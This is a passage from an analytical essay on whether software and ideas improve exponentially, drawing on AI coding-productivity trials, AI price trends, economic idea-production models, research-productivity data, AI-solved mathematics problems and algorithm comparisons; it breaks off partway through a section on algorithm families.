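Tools that write code could save much of the programmer's remaining effort, perhaps including some of the essential part. In 1986, Brooks expected little from AI because "the hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it."

The first careful trial of modern AI tools, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), found that the tools slowed developers down. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Developers took 19% longer when they could use it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and after the trial they still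 believed it had saved 20%.

The slowdown applies to early-2025 tools and to developers with an average of five years' experience on their project, so it is weak evidence about today's tools. The gap between what developers believed and what happened matters more now, because so much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

When METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025, ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered the results unreliable and the true speedup probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour,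 which probably made the problem worse.

Records of what developers produce show larger effects, but their size depends heavily on the measure. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared over 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all generations of tools combined, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved bundles of changes) but only 1.3 times as many releases. The number of new apps rose in most of the marketplaces examined, but people's total use of new apps did not rise.

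Demirer and his co-authors attribute the shrinking effect to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two inputs have equal weight in their formula at one stage and human effort stays fixed, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%. The gain is capped, as in Brooks's arithmetic, and the cap rises only if AI also takes over the reviewing and deciding. The comparison wasn't randomised, but it does show why lines of code are a poor measure of progress.

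Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, but still infers that coding agents more than double a researcher's output. That estimate depends on lines of code being as useful and concise as they were before 2025.

In a July 2026 analysis, Epoch AI tried to measure the work in code instead of its length. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change by 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By these estimates, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on 2.0% of their working days in the second quarter of 2025. The share fell to 0.7% in the next quarter and reached 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

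A person can't do 24 hours of work in a normal working day, so AI is the most likely explanation for much of the rise. The size of the gain is less certain. The data for the first quarter cover only 101 working days, so 2.0% is about two days. On a typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the figures as an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something simpler.

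METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. On one version of the question, the median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. The multiple therefore rose 54% in the first year and is forecast to rise 25% in the second, so even these respondents expect growth to slow.

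### The falling price of AI output

The price of using AI models has followed a very different pattern. Language models differ from the programs Brooks had in mind because people write relatively little of them by hand, and training sets the billions of parameters that largely determine their output. Developers can enlarge a model by adding more of the same parts, much as chipmakers add transistors.

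Companies charge for a model's output by the token, a word or piece of a word. In a 2025 study, Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that matched past levels of performance on six benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12. In Epoch AI's fitted trend, the price of matching GPT-4's score on this test fell 40-fold per year.

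Across all the levels, the rate of decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year. The 900-fold figure is based on only four models, released within a seven-month period in 2024, with their trend extrapolated to a full year. Epoch AI doubted that the fastest declines would continue.

A lower price per token also doesn't guarantee a cheaper answer, because newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) instead calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the cost of achieving a given score fell 5- to 10-fold per year.

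Gundlach and colleagues then separated the causes of the price decline. Anyone may run an open-weight model, so competition keeps prices close to the cost of running it. If prices fall faster for all models than for open-weight ones, the difference roughly measures how much profit margins are shrinking. They divided the open-weight decline by the improvement in hardware price-performance and attributed the remainder to algorithms. The table shows the yearly factors that follow from their results, with each cause's share of the total on a logarithmic scale.

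| Test | Total fall in cost | Competition | Hardware | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× | 1.15× (9%) | 1.43× (21%) | 3.2× (70%) |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7× | 2.5× (37%) | 1.43× (15%) | 3.3× (48%) |

The two tests give nearly the same estimate for algorithms, a little over threefold per year, and differ mainly on competition. If this estimate is right, the software behind AI output improves much faster than the hardware. But "algorithms" here includes everything not explained by the other two causes, such as better training data and training small models to imitate large ones. A company can also make a model cheaper to run by spending more on its training, and the price of output doesn't show that expense separately.

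The estimate is also imprecise, with a 90% interval on the science test of 1.5 to 6.8, and it depends on which models are included. The algorithmic factor on the same test is 0.85, meaning no progress, when all open-weight models are included rather than only those that set a new best combination of price and score. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the other models had different aims, such as speed. That is plausible, but choosing only the record-setters also makes a rapid decline easier to find. On a software engineering test, they had only 13 usable data points, too few to rule out zero progress.

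These results also do not establish that the decline is exponential. The statistical model assumes a constant percentage rate of decline and estimates that rate, but nineteen months of price data is not enough to test the assumption. The rate also varied with performance. On the science test, prices fell 31-fold per year among the highest-scoring models and only 1.7-fold among the lowest-scoring. This pattern could arise if prices drop quickly soon after an ability appears and more slowly later.

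Some of the improvements behind the decline can happen only once, like the rewriting of the Python program. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) gives the example of a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the model. A model by the Chinese company DeepSeek uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, which cuts the computation per token 18-fold compared with using them all. Developers can refine this design after adopting it, but for the price to keep falling threefold per year, they have to keep finding other changes of similar value.

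Later work still relies on the threefold estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) gave it half the weight in a combined estimate of efficiency progress and noted that it was close to the rate at which the first stage of training becomes more efficient.

Any given level of performance gets cheaper over time, but the best available performance gets more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold per year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. When they held cost constant, scores on the science test improved only about half as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that newer training methods work mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs, which would keep running costs high. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026)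 replies that the cost of reaching any given level falls quickly. Both can be true, because users pay less each year for the same answer but more if they always want the best model.

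## Economic models of how ideas grow

Records of prices and productivity show how fast software has improved, but not what kept the improvements coming. Economists face the same question about whole economies. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and most models of how new ideas produce such growth use some version of this equation:

dA/dt = θ · E^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. For software, A could be how much useful work a program does with a fixed amount of compute. The left side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises. E is research input, such as researchers' time and the compute they use for experiments, and θ (theta) is a constant that depends on the units. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this equation the Jones law of motion, after the economist Charles Jones.

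The two exponents matter most. They are easier to understand after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of technology:

(dA/dt) / A = θ · E^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much a larger research effort helps at any one time. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ = 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly further improvement gets harder. If β = 1, the same researchers achieve only half the percentage growth once technology has doubled. If β = 0.2, they still achieve 87% of it.

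Two opposing effects determine β. Jones (2004) explains in *Growth and Ideas* that earlier discoveries can help researchers make new ones, but researchers also tend to make the easiest discoveries first, which leaves harder ones for later. When β is between 0 and 1, the first effect is stronger, so each researcher adds more to A per year as A grows, but not enough to keep the percentage growth steady. When β is above 1, each researcher adds less to A per year as A grows.

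### Constant research input

If research input never changes, growth is exponential only when β is exactly 0. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, makes this assumption in a model that treats technology as a stock of designs. Any number of people can use the same design at once, unlike a machine. A company that has paid engineers to design a hard disk can build a second factory without paying for the design again. The number of new designs per year is proportional to the number of skilled researchers multiplied by the number of existing designs, so λ = 1 and β = 0, and a fixed group of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever.

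Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result" of the model. He made the assumption partly because it simplified the algebra and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were running out.

But Romer's equation also implies that doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) argued that the records of industrialised countries contradict this. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) reported that US research employment had grown sixfold over four decades while productivity growth stayed roughly constant. Some later models keep β = 0 for each product but let the number of products grow with the research workforce, so that the number of researchers per product stays the same. These models work only if research on a single product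 doesn't get harder, and measurements so far suggest it does.

When β is above 0, a constant research effort still improves technology, but the improvement follows a power law. If β = 1, technology improves by the same amount every year. If β = 0.5, it eventually rises with the square of time.

### Growing research input

With β above 0, steady exponential growth needs a research effort that also grows exponentially. The growth rate of technology stays constant only if E^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β. Suppose research input grows at rate g_E and technology at rate g_A. Then E^λ grows at rate λ · g_E and A^β at rate β · g_A. Setting these equal gives:

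g_A = (λ / β) · g_E

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. If r = 2, technology grows twice as fast as research input, and if r = 0.5, it grows half as fast. The growth rates here are continuous, meaning each is the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor.

Technology growth above this rate slows down, because the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster than research effort, and growth below it speeds up for the opposite reason. The adjustment can take a very long time. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, considered growth that starts at 2% a year and has a long-run rate of 1%. Growth takes 14 years to fall halfway, to 1.5%, if β = 3, roughly the value for the American economy, and 203 years if β = 0.2, roughly the value for computer chips.

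So a field with a low β can grow at a nearly constant rate for decades before settling at the rate its research effort can sustain. Dividing the growth rate of output by the growth rate of input gives r only after both rates have settled, and steady past growth doesn't prove that they have. Steadily growing input doesn't guarantee smooth progress either. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) presents a related model in which innovation itself can make growth unstable and produce cycles.

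In the equation, technology grows exponentially because research does, but the growth in research also needs an explanation. In Jones's models, research grows with the population because a fixed share of people do research. He argues that every model of steady exponential growth contains some quantity that grows in proportion to its own size, and that even a slight departure from proportionality makes growth fade or explode. Romer used ideas as that quantity, while Jones chose people because they reproduce in proportion to their number.

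Jones's choice is easier to defend, but it explains only slow growth. He roughly estimates that population growth contributed 0.3 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in American income per person since 1950. Most of the rest came from longer schooling and from a larger share of people doing research, and neither can rise indefinitely. Any field whose research workforce grows faster than the population is drawing people from other work. If this model is right, progress in software will slow when there are no more people to draw, unless something other than people can do the research.

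### Research input that grows with technology

Computers could do some of it. Suppose that programs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that a program twice as efficient does twice as much research. Research input is then proportional to the level of technology, or E = cA, where c is a constant. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works through this case. Replacing E with cA in the growth-rate equation gives:

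(dA/dt) / A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

When λ is greater than β, so that r is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate and technology grows faster than exponentially. When r = 1, growth is exactly exponential, as in Kurzweil's simplest model of accelerating returns, where λ and β both equal 1. When r is below 1, the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the programs' ability to find them, and growth slows to a power law. Eth and Davidson (2025) apply this threshold to AI research in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

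### A worked example

Suppose that λ = 1 and r = 1.2, which makes β about 0.83, and that research input has been growing by 50% a year long enough for technology to reach its steady growth rate. The continuous growth rate of input is ln 1.5, or 0.405. Multiplying this by r gives technology's continuous growth rate, 0.487. Since e^0.487 is about 1.63, technology grows by about 63% a year, or about 130-fold in ten years.

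If research input stops growing when A is 1, the equation gives A = (1 + 0.405t)^1.2 after t years, so A is only about 7 after ten years. Technology still improves by 50% in the first year, but by only 11% in the tenth. The table also includes the case where input grows in proportion to technology. All three rows start with the same growth rate.

| Research input | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
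|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Grows 50% a year | 1.6 | 2.6 | 11 | 130 |
| Grows in proportion to technology | 1.7 | 2.9 | 23 | about 21,900 |

The steady growth rate depends only on r, the ratio of λ to β, but the slowdown in the first row depends on their separate values, which are harder to measure. If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.42, r is still 1.2, and technology still grows by 63% a year when input grows by 50%. Ten years of constant input, however, bring a 14-fold improvement instead of a sevenfold one, because difficulty rises more slowly.

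In the third row, the formula reaches infinity after 12.3 years, so it must stop describing reality before then. *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, a 2026 paper on the timing of such explosions, gives a precedent. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate instead levelled off and declined, as Jones notes. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), frictions usually turn such growth into an S-curve long before it becomes infinite.

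Ord also shows that reaching infinity at a fixed date depends on using a power of A in the equation. If dA/dt equalled A · log A, growth would always be faster than exponential but A would never become infinite. The equation also treats feedback as continuous, whereas a real system needs time to design and build its successor. Ord finds that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless this time shrinks towards zero.

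### Why improvement might follow this equation

The equation can't show that a technology improves exponentially, because users often choose the measure of technology to fit the equation. Erdil and colleagues recommend using the equation where exponentially growing input should eventually lead to exponentially growing output, and they suggest deciding on that basis whether A should be a measure, its logarithm or its exponential. Chess ratings rose in a straight line while computing power grew exponentially, so by this rule A would be the exponential of the rating.

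Data on research input don't help much either. Erdil and colleagues often found that no available measure of input fit the record significantly better than assuming λ = 0, which would mean that research effort makes no difference. That is hard to believe, so the records are probably too short and noisy, or the measures leave out something important, such as the compute used in experiments. The equation would be more convincing if it followed from an account of how people find ideas.

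Many new ideas combine old ones. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, based a model on this and compared research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, 100 can form 4,950, and 1,000 can form 499,500. If a fixed share of pairs were useful and testing them cost nothing, the stock of ideas would grow faster than exponentially.

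But testing takes resources, and Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited by people's ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones, not their ability to think of new combinations. In his model, ideas need not run out, but once testing becomes the limit, having more untried combinations no longer speeds up growth. Making research cheaper may not always help either. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) simulates a recombination model in which AI performs a growing share of research tasks. Beyond a certain share, further automation slows the growth of knowledge because researchers combine ideas that are too similar.

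Samuel Kortum's model treats research as a random search, without combining ideas. Each draw is a possible production technique, and people adopt it only if it beats the best one so far. After N draws from an unchanging pool, the next draw has about a 1/N chance of setting a record. A thousand draws produce about 7.5 records on average, and a million produce only about 14.4. The number of draws must therefore grow exponentially for researchers to keep setting records at a steady rate. This would explain why American research employment grew so much while the number of patents per year hardly changed.

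The size of the improvements depends on how common exceptionally good techniques are. The best of N draws should be roughly the value that one draw in N exceeds. In a Pareto distribution, which is fat-tailed, the chance that a draw exceeds x is x^(−α), where a smaller α means that extreme values are more common. Setting this chance equal to 1/N gives x = N^(1/α), so the best draw grows as a power of N. In a thin-tailed distribution such as the exponential, the chance is e^(−x). The same calculation gives x = ln N, so the best draw grows only with the logarithm of N.

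| Number of draws | Best draw, fat tail (α = 3) | Best draw, thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 10 | 6.9 |
| 1 million | 100 | 13.8 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 20.7 |

Each thousandfold increase in draws multiplies the fat-tailed result by ten but adds 6.9 to the thin-tailed one. So if the number of draws grows exponentially, technology grows exponentially with a fat tail and linearly with a thin one.

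The idea production equation follows from the fat-tailed case, where ideas get harder to find because each new best idea is harder to beat than the last. If researchers make E draws a year and A = N^(1/α), then dA/dt = (1/α) · E · A^(1−α). This is the original equation with λ = 1 and β = α, so r = 1/α.

In an earlier version of his paper, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), Kortum proved that only a Pareto distribution turns a steady flow of record-setting ideas into steady percentage growth. He assumed this fat-tailed distribution because productivity had grown that way, rather than deriving it from anything more basic, so the model can't be separate evidence that growth is exponential. He also assumed that α is greater than 1, which gives the draws a finite average and keeps r below 1. An r of 1.2 would need a distribution with an infinite average or something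 the model leaves out, such as discoveries that improve the pool from which later researchers draw.

Romer's assumption requires an even fatter tail. With a constant number of draws per year, growth is exponential only if the chance of exceeding x falls in proportion to 1/log x. A millionfold improvement would then be half as likely as a thousandfold one. In a Pareto distribution with α = 1, it would be a thousandth as likely.

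Jones (2023), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, showed that combinations can produce exponential growth without a fat tail. He compared ideas to recipes in which a cook can include or leave out each of n ingredients, giving 2^n possible recipes. Most may be useless (the economist George Akerlof reportedly gave the example of chicken ice cream), but the best of 2^n draws from the thin-tailed distribution above is about ln(2^n), or 0.69n. With ten ingredients, there are 1,024 recipes and the best scores about 6.9, while with 20 there are about a million and the best scores about 13.9. Doubling the number of ingredients doubles the best score, so if the number of ingredients grows exponentially, technology does too.

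The number of ingredients still needs to grow exponentially, and in Jones's model this growth again comes from a growing population of researchers. He also assumes that researchers can evaluate all the recipes that each new ingredient makes possible. This is the model's weakest point, because a cook who already has 40 ingredients gets about a trillion new recipes by adding one more. Weitzman thought testing recipes was what limited growth.

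Hanson favoured the explanation that software improves because cheaper computers let people try more ideas. The shape of the tail also affects this explanation. When computing power doubles, people can run about twice as many trials, far fewer than they would need to test every combination of a growing set of ingredients. If the quality of algorithms follows a fat-tailed distribution, exponentially more trials would make software improve exponentially. If the distribution is thin-tailed, software would improve only linearly, unless researchers can rule out many combinations without testing them.

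In Kortum's model, the number of valuable new ideas per year stays constant because each idea brings the same average percentage improvement. In Jones's model, each new idea brings a smaller percentage improvement, so the number has to grow exponentially. Jones cites rising numbers of patents and academic publications as evidence for his model. Kortum had found no clear upward trend in American patents, but he counted only inventions patented first in the United States and acknowledged that including foreign ones would show a rise. Changes in patent law can also alter the number of patents even if the number of ideas doesn't change, so patents are weak evidence for either model.

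## Counts of ideas in science and the economy

Scientific papers are easier to count than inventions, and their number has grown exponentially for a long time. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price argued in the 1960s that science grows in proportion to its existing size. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he predicted that this growth would level off in an S-curve, because a society has only so many people and so much money to give to research.

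Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, fitted exponential curves and S-curves to four databases of publications, one of which goes back to 1665. The total number of papers grew by 4.1% a year on average, doubling every 17.3 years. An exponential curve fitted the whole record better than an S-curve, but the S-curve fitted slightly better for the physical and technical sciences alone. A model in which the growth rate changes between historical periods fitted much better than either.

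| Period | Growth in total papers per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.9% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.6% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.8% | 18.7 years |
| Since 1952 | 5.1% | 14.0 years |

Growth of about 5% a year for more than sixty years is good evidence of exponential growth within that period. The longer record is less convincing, because a curve that can bend wherever the data bend will fit many different histories. The shape also depends on the method of counting. Bornmann and Mutz (2014), in an earlier paper with the same title, counted the works that other papers cite and found three phases, with the growth rate roughly tripling from each phase to the next. That would be faster than exponential growth, but a count of cited works misses old papers that nobody cites any more, so it probably exaggerates the acceleration.

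The growth in the number of scientific papers mostly reflects growth in the number of scientists. Bornmann and his co-authors cite a study by Fanelli and Larivière of over 40,000 scientists, which found that the number of papers per scientist, adjusted for co-authorship, has not risen in a century. The growth in papers is therefore better evidence that research input has grown exponentially than that ideas have.

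### Concepts and disruption

Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, measured the number of concepts in a field by splitting article titles into phrases, such as "scanning tunneling microscopy", and counting the different phrases in a batch of 10,000 from each period. Because the batch size is fixed, publishing more papers on the same topics doesn't raise the count. In physics, astronomy and biomedicine, the number of distinct concepts grew roughly linearly while the number of papers grew exponentially. Large teams also covered fewer concepts than small teams did in the same amount of literature, so the growth in team size may partly explain why concepts grew more slowly than papers.

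The linear result is weaker evidence against exponential growth than it seems, because each count comes from a batch of 10,000 phrases and can never exceed 10,000. If a field had 10,000 equally common concepts, a batch would contain about 6,300 different ones. With 20,000 concepts the count would rise to only about 7,900, and with 40,000 to about 8,800. Milojević found similar trends with larger batches, so the real counts are probably well below the limit. Still, the method measures variety in a sample of fixed size, and the total number of concepts could be growing faster. *Freshness and Informativity Weighted Cognitive Extent* (2024) adds that the method gives every phrase the same weight, even though some are much more informative than others.

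Researchers also disagree about whether papers have become less original. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents on an index from −1 to 1. A paper scores highly if later work cites it without citing its sources, which suggests that it has replaced them. The average score for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010, although the number of high-scoring papers per year stayed about the same. *Dimensions* (2023), a paper about a publication database of that name, reproduces the decline, and *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) lists many other studies that found one. But *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the fall to missing data. Papers with no recorded references tend to get the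 maximum score, and better record-keeping has made them a smaller share of recent records. Other databases could show the same decline if their old records have the same gaps, so the index is poor evidence that ideas are getting less original.

### Research productivity

Another approach is to measure what ideas achieve instead of counting them. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, defined research productivity as follows:

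research productivity = growth rate of technology ÷ effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. If technology keeps improving by 2% a year while the number of researchers doubles, research productivity has halved, whereas in Romer's model it stays constant.

The best-known result concerns Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but Bloom and colleagues found that the research effort needed to sustain that pace grew 18-fold. The table shows the average yearly decline in research productivity for this and other cases. The crop figures count research on better seeds.

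| Case | Period | Fall in research productivity per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 10 years |
| Maize yields | 1969–2009 | 9.9% | 7 years |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 7.3% | 9 years |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6.1% | 11 years |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 3.4% | 21 years |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 3.5% | 20 years |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 5.1% | 14 years |

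Across the economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Researchers spreading their work over more products might explain this economy-wide fall, but it can't explain the figures for chips and individual crops, which follow the same product throughout.

Research productivity does not always decline steadily. Bloom and his co-authors measured it for cancer by comparing the years of life saved by better survival with the number of published clinical trials. Productivity rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each trial in 1985 to just over one by 2006. They suggested that in some fields ideas may get easier to find before they get harder.

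Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. The number of transistors per chip doubled 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014, which multiplied it by about three million. Measured by transistors added per researcher, research productivity rose about 165,000-fold, instead of falling 18-fold as it does when measured by percentage growth. Percentages are a reasonable choice here, since an extra thousand transistors would have transformed a chip in 1971 and would make no difference today. The objection also doesn't apply to the drug figures, because they count new drugs approved each year. Research effort grew ninefold while annual approvals less than doubled.

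Research effort is also hard to assign to a single result. A chipmaker's research makes chips faster, cheaper and more energy-efficient, and dividing all of it by the growth in transistor numbers ignores those benefits. Researchers may also duplicate each other's work. If crowding of this kind means that output depends only on the square root of their number, an 18-fold increase in researchers has the effect of a 4.2-fold increase. Crowding then accounts for half of the yearly decline in research productivity, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas accounts for the other half. Progress would still take just as many researchers, but the split would matter for forecasts because shrinking the field would reduce crowding without making ideas easier to find.

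People also read too much into the title of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* *Draft for comment*, an essay on the Progress Forum, argues that ideas can get harder to find without causing stagnation, since research effort can grow too. Under the idea production equation, with no duplication, chips would have improved about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, from 1971 to 2014 even if research had stayed at its 1971 level. The actual improvement was three-millionfold.

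Bloom and his co-authors' chip result is the closest comparison to software, which they did not measure. It suggests that a technology can improve exponentially for decades while its researchers become steadily less productive. This fall in productivity can't be seen from the number of transistors alone.

### Constant steps or constant percentages

Economists measure an economy's technology by total factor productivity, which is how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. Nobody observes it directly, as The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* explains, so economists subtract the growth due to extra workers and machines from total growth and treat the rest as productivity growth. The result includes the effects of measurement errors and anything else that changes output, so it is only a rough guide to ideas.

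Growth models usually assume that productivity rises by a constant percentage. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) found that it instead rises by a constant amount, across countries and periods. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points every year, its growth rate falls from 2% to 1% after fifty years, even though innovation has not weakened. This path is hard to tell apart from steady 2% growth for a decade or more. Productivity is 120 instead of 122 after ten years, but 200 instead of 269 after fifty.

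The size of the yearly step changes occasionally. Philippon found changes in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. This weakens the contrast with exponential growth, because a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can look much like an exponential over several centuries. Whether growth is linear then depends on the length of the period and on whether another change is coming, which the model doesn't predict.

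A comment in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon’s paper on TFP growth being linear* summarises a critique from the forum LessWrong. According to the critique, exponentials fit the longer record better in a fair comparison, and the linear model fits recent data better mainly because of its assumptions about random errors. If yearly shocks to productivity stay about the same size, a model in which they grow with productivity will fit badly even when the underlying trend is exponential.

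Philippon has since returned to the question with Callum Jones (not Charles Jones) and David López-Salido. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) started from the assumption that the linear model was unlikely to be right, but the American data still favoured it. Professional forecasts and productivity records from other countries also fitted it. This strengthens the case for the linear model in the postwar decades more than over the longer run, where the changes in step size matter most.

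Linear growth would only slightly weaken Bloom's result for the whole economy. If productivity has risen by the same amount each year since the 1930s while research effort has grown 23-fold, each researcher's contribution has fallen by a factor of 23 instead of 41. Software could still improve exponentially even if the whole economy grew linearly. People spend a smaller share of their income on things that become very cheap, so an economy can grow slowly while some of its products improve quickly.

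### Solved problems in mathematics

Ideas can be counted more directly in mathematics, because mathematicians publish lists of open problems and generally agree on when one has been solved. In 2026, AI caused a sudden jump in the number solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were solved in six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record was four in a year.

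djbinder ranked the problems by how often papers mention them. This avoids relying on anyone's opinion of which problems are important, and it prevents a flood of easy results from swamping the count. But mentions measure fame better than difficulty. A problem in a crowded field collects more of them than an equally hard one in a field with few researchers.

Thirty-two problems in six months is 16 times the rate of the previous record year. But exponential growth would require the rate to rise by a similar percentage in each period, and here it was low for three decades and then very high for half a year. The data so far are consistent with the rate staying where it is, continuing to rise, or falling back once AI has solved the problems within its reach.

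The dates of the solutions are also misleading, because companies choose when to publish. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that these included 90 of the 500 problems that AI models had ranked highest. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the company had given its agents 4,000 problems, and they found the solutions within weeks. A month-by-month chart would show a spike in October, partly because OpenAI published everything together. The release also resembles clearing a backlog. Mathematicians had collected the 4,000 problems over decades, and a new tool solved about 9% of them almost at once. Running the same tool again on the rest would probably solve far fewer.

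A fixed list can't support exponential growth for long. At most 68 of djbinder's 100 problems are left, and at the recent pace they would last about a year. Counting could continue only if people or AI systems added new problems of similar importance. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that good conjectures come slowly, because mathematicians form them while struggling with older ones. A passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison likewise says good open problems are being mined "in a non-renewable fashion". AI may also turn out to be good at posing problems, but a count of solutions doesn't measure that.

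Longer lists avoid running out but include less important problems. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of Paul Erdős's problems changed from "open" to "solved" on one website between the start of 2024 and August 2025, though mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*, a student's website launched in late November 2026 listed 2,616 reported solutions within days. Many concerned minor questions about sequences of whole numbers, and some agents had proved statements that didn't match the original problem. Combining these counts into one series would show rapid growth, mostly because the later problems were less important.

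Solving more problems doesn't necessarily make software better, even when the problems are about algorithms. The October results included a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing, but Aaronson does not expect anyone to use it in practice soon (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026).

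## Old and new algorithms compared on the same computer

The most direct way to measure how much algorithms have improved is to run an old program and a new one on the same computer, so that better hardware can't explain the difference. Researchers can also compare algorithms without running them, by calculating how many steps each one needs.

### Why the gain depends on the size of the problem

A program that sorts a list of n names by comparing every name with every other needs about n² steps, so a list ten times as long takes a hundred times as much work. A program that sorts small pieces of the list and then merges them needs about n × log₂ n steps, which is fewer by a factor of about n ÷ log₂ n.

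| Names in the list | Steps, first program | Steps, second program | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 33 | 3× |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100× |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000× |
| 1 billion | 10¹⁸ | 30 billion | 33 million× |

So no single number describes how much better the second program is. A company whose lists grow from a thousand names to a million gets a further 500-fold gain from an algorithm it already had. Some improvements in AI training also help more at larger scales.

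### 113 families of algorithms

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, counted steps in this way for 113 families of algorithms, where a family is all the algorithms that solve the same problem. They chose families described as important in textbooks and traced their histories through more than 1,100 research papers. A new algorithm counted as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the input. The average family had eight algorithms but only 1.44 improvements on the first one.

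They converted each family's total gain into a yearly rate:

yearly improvement = (steps of old algorithm ÷ steps of new algorithm)^(1/years) − 1

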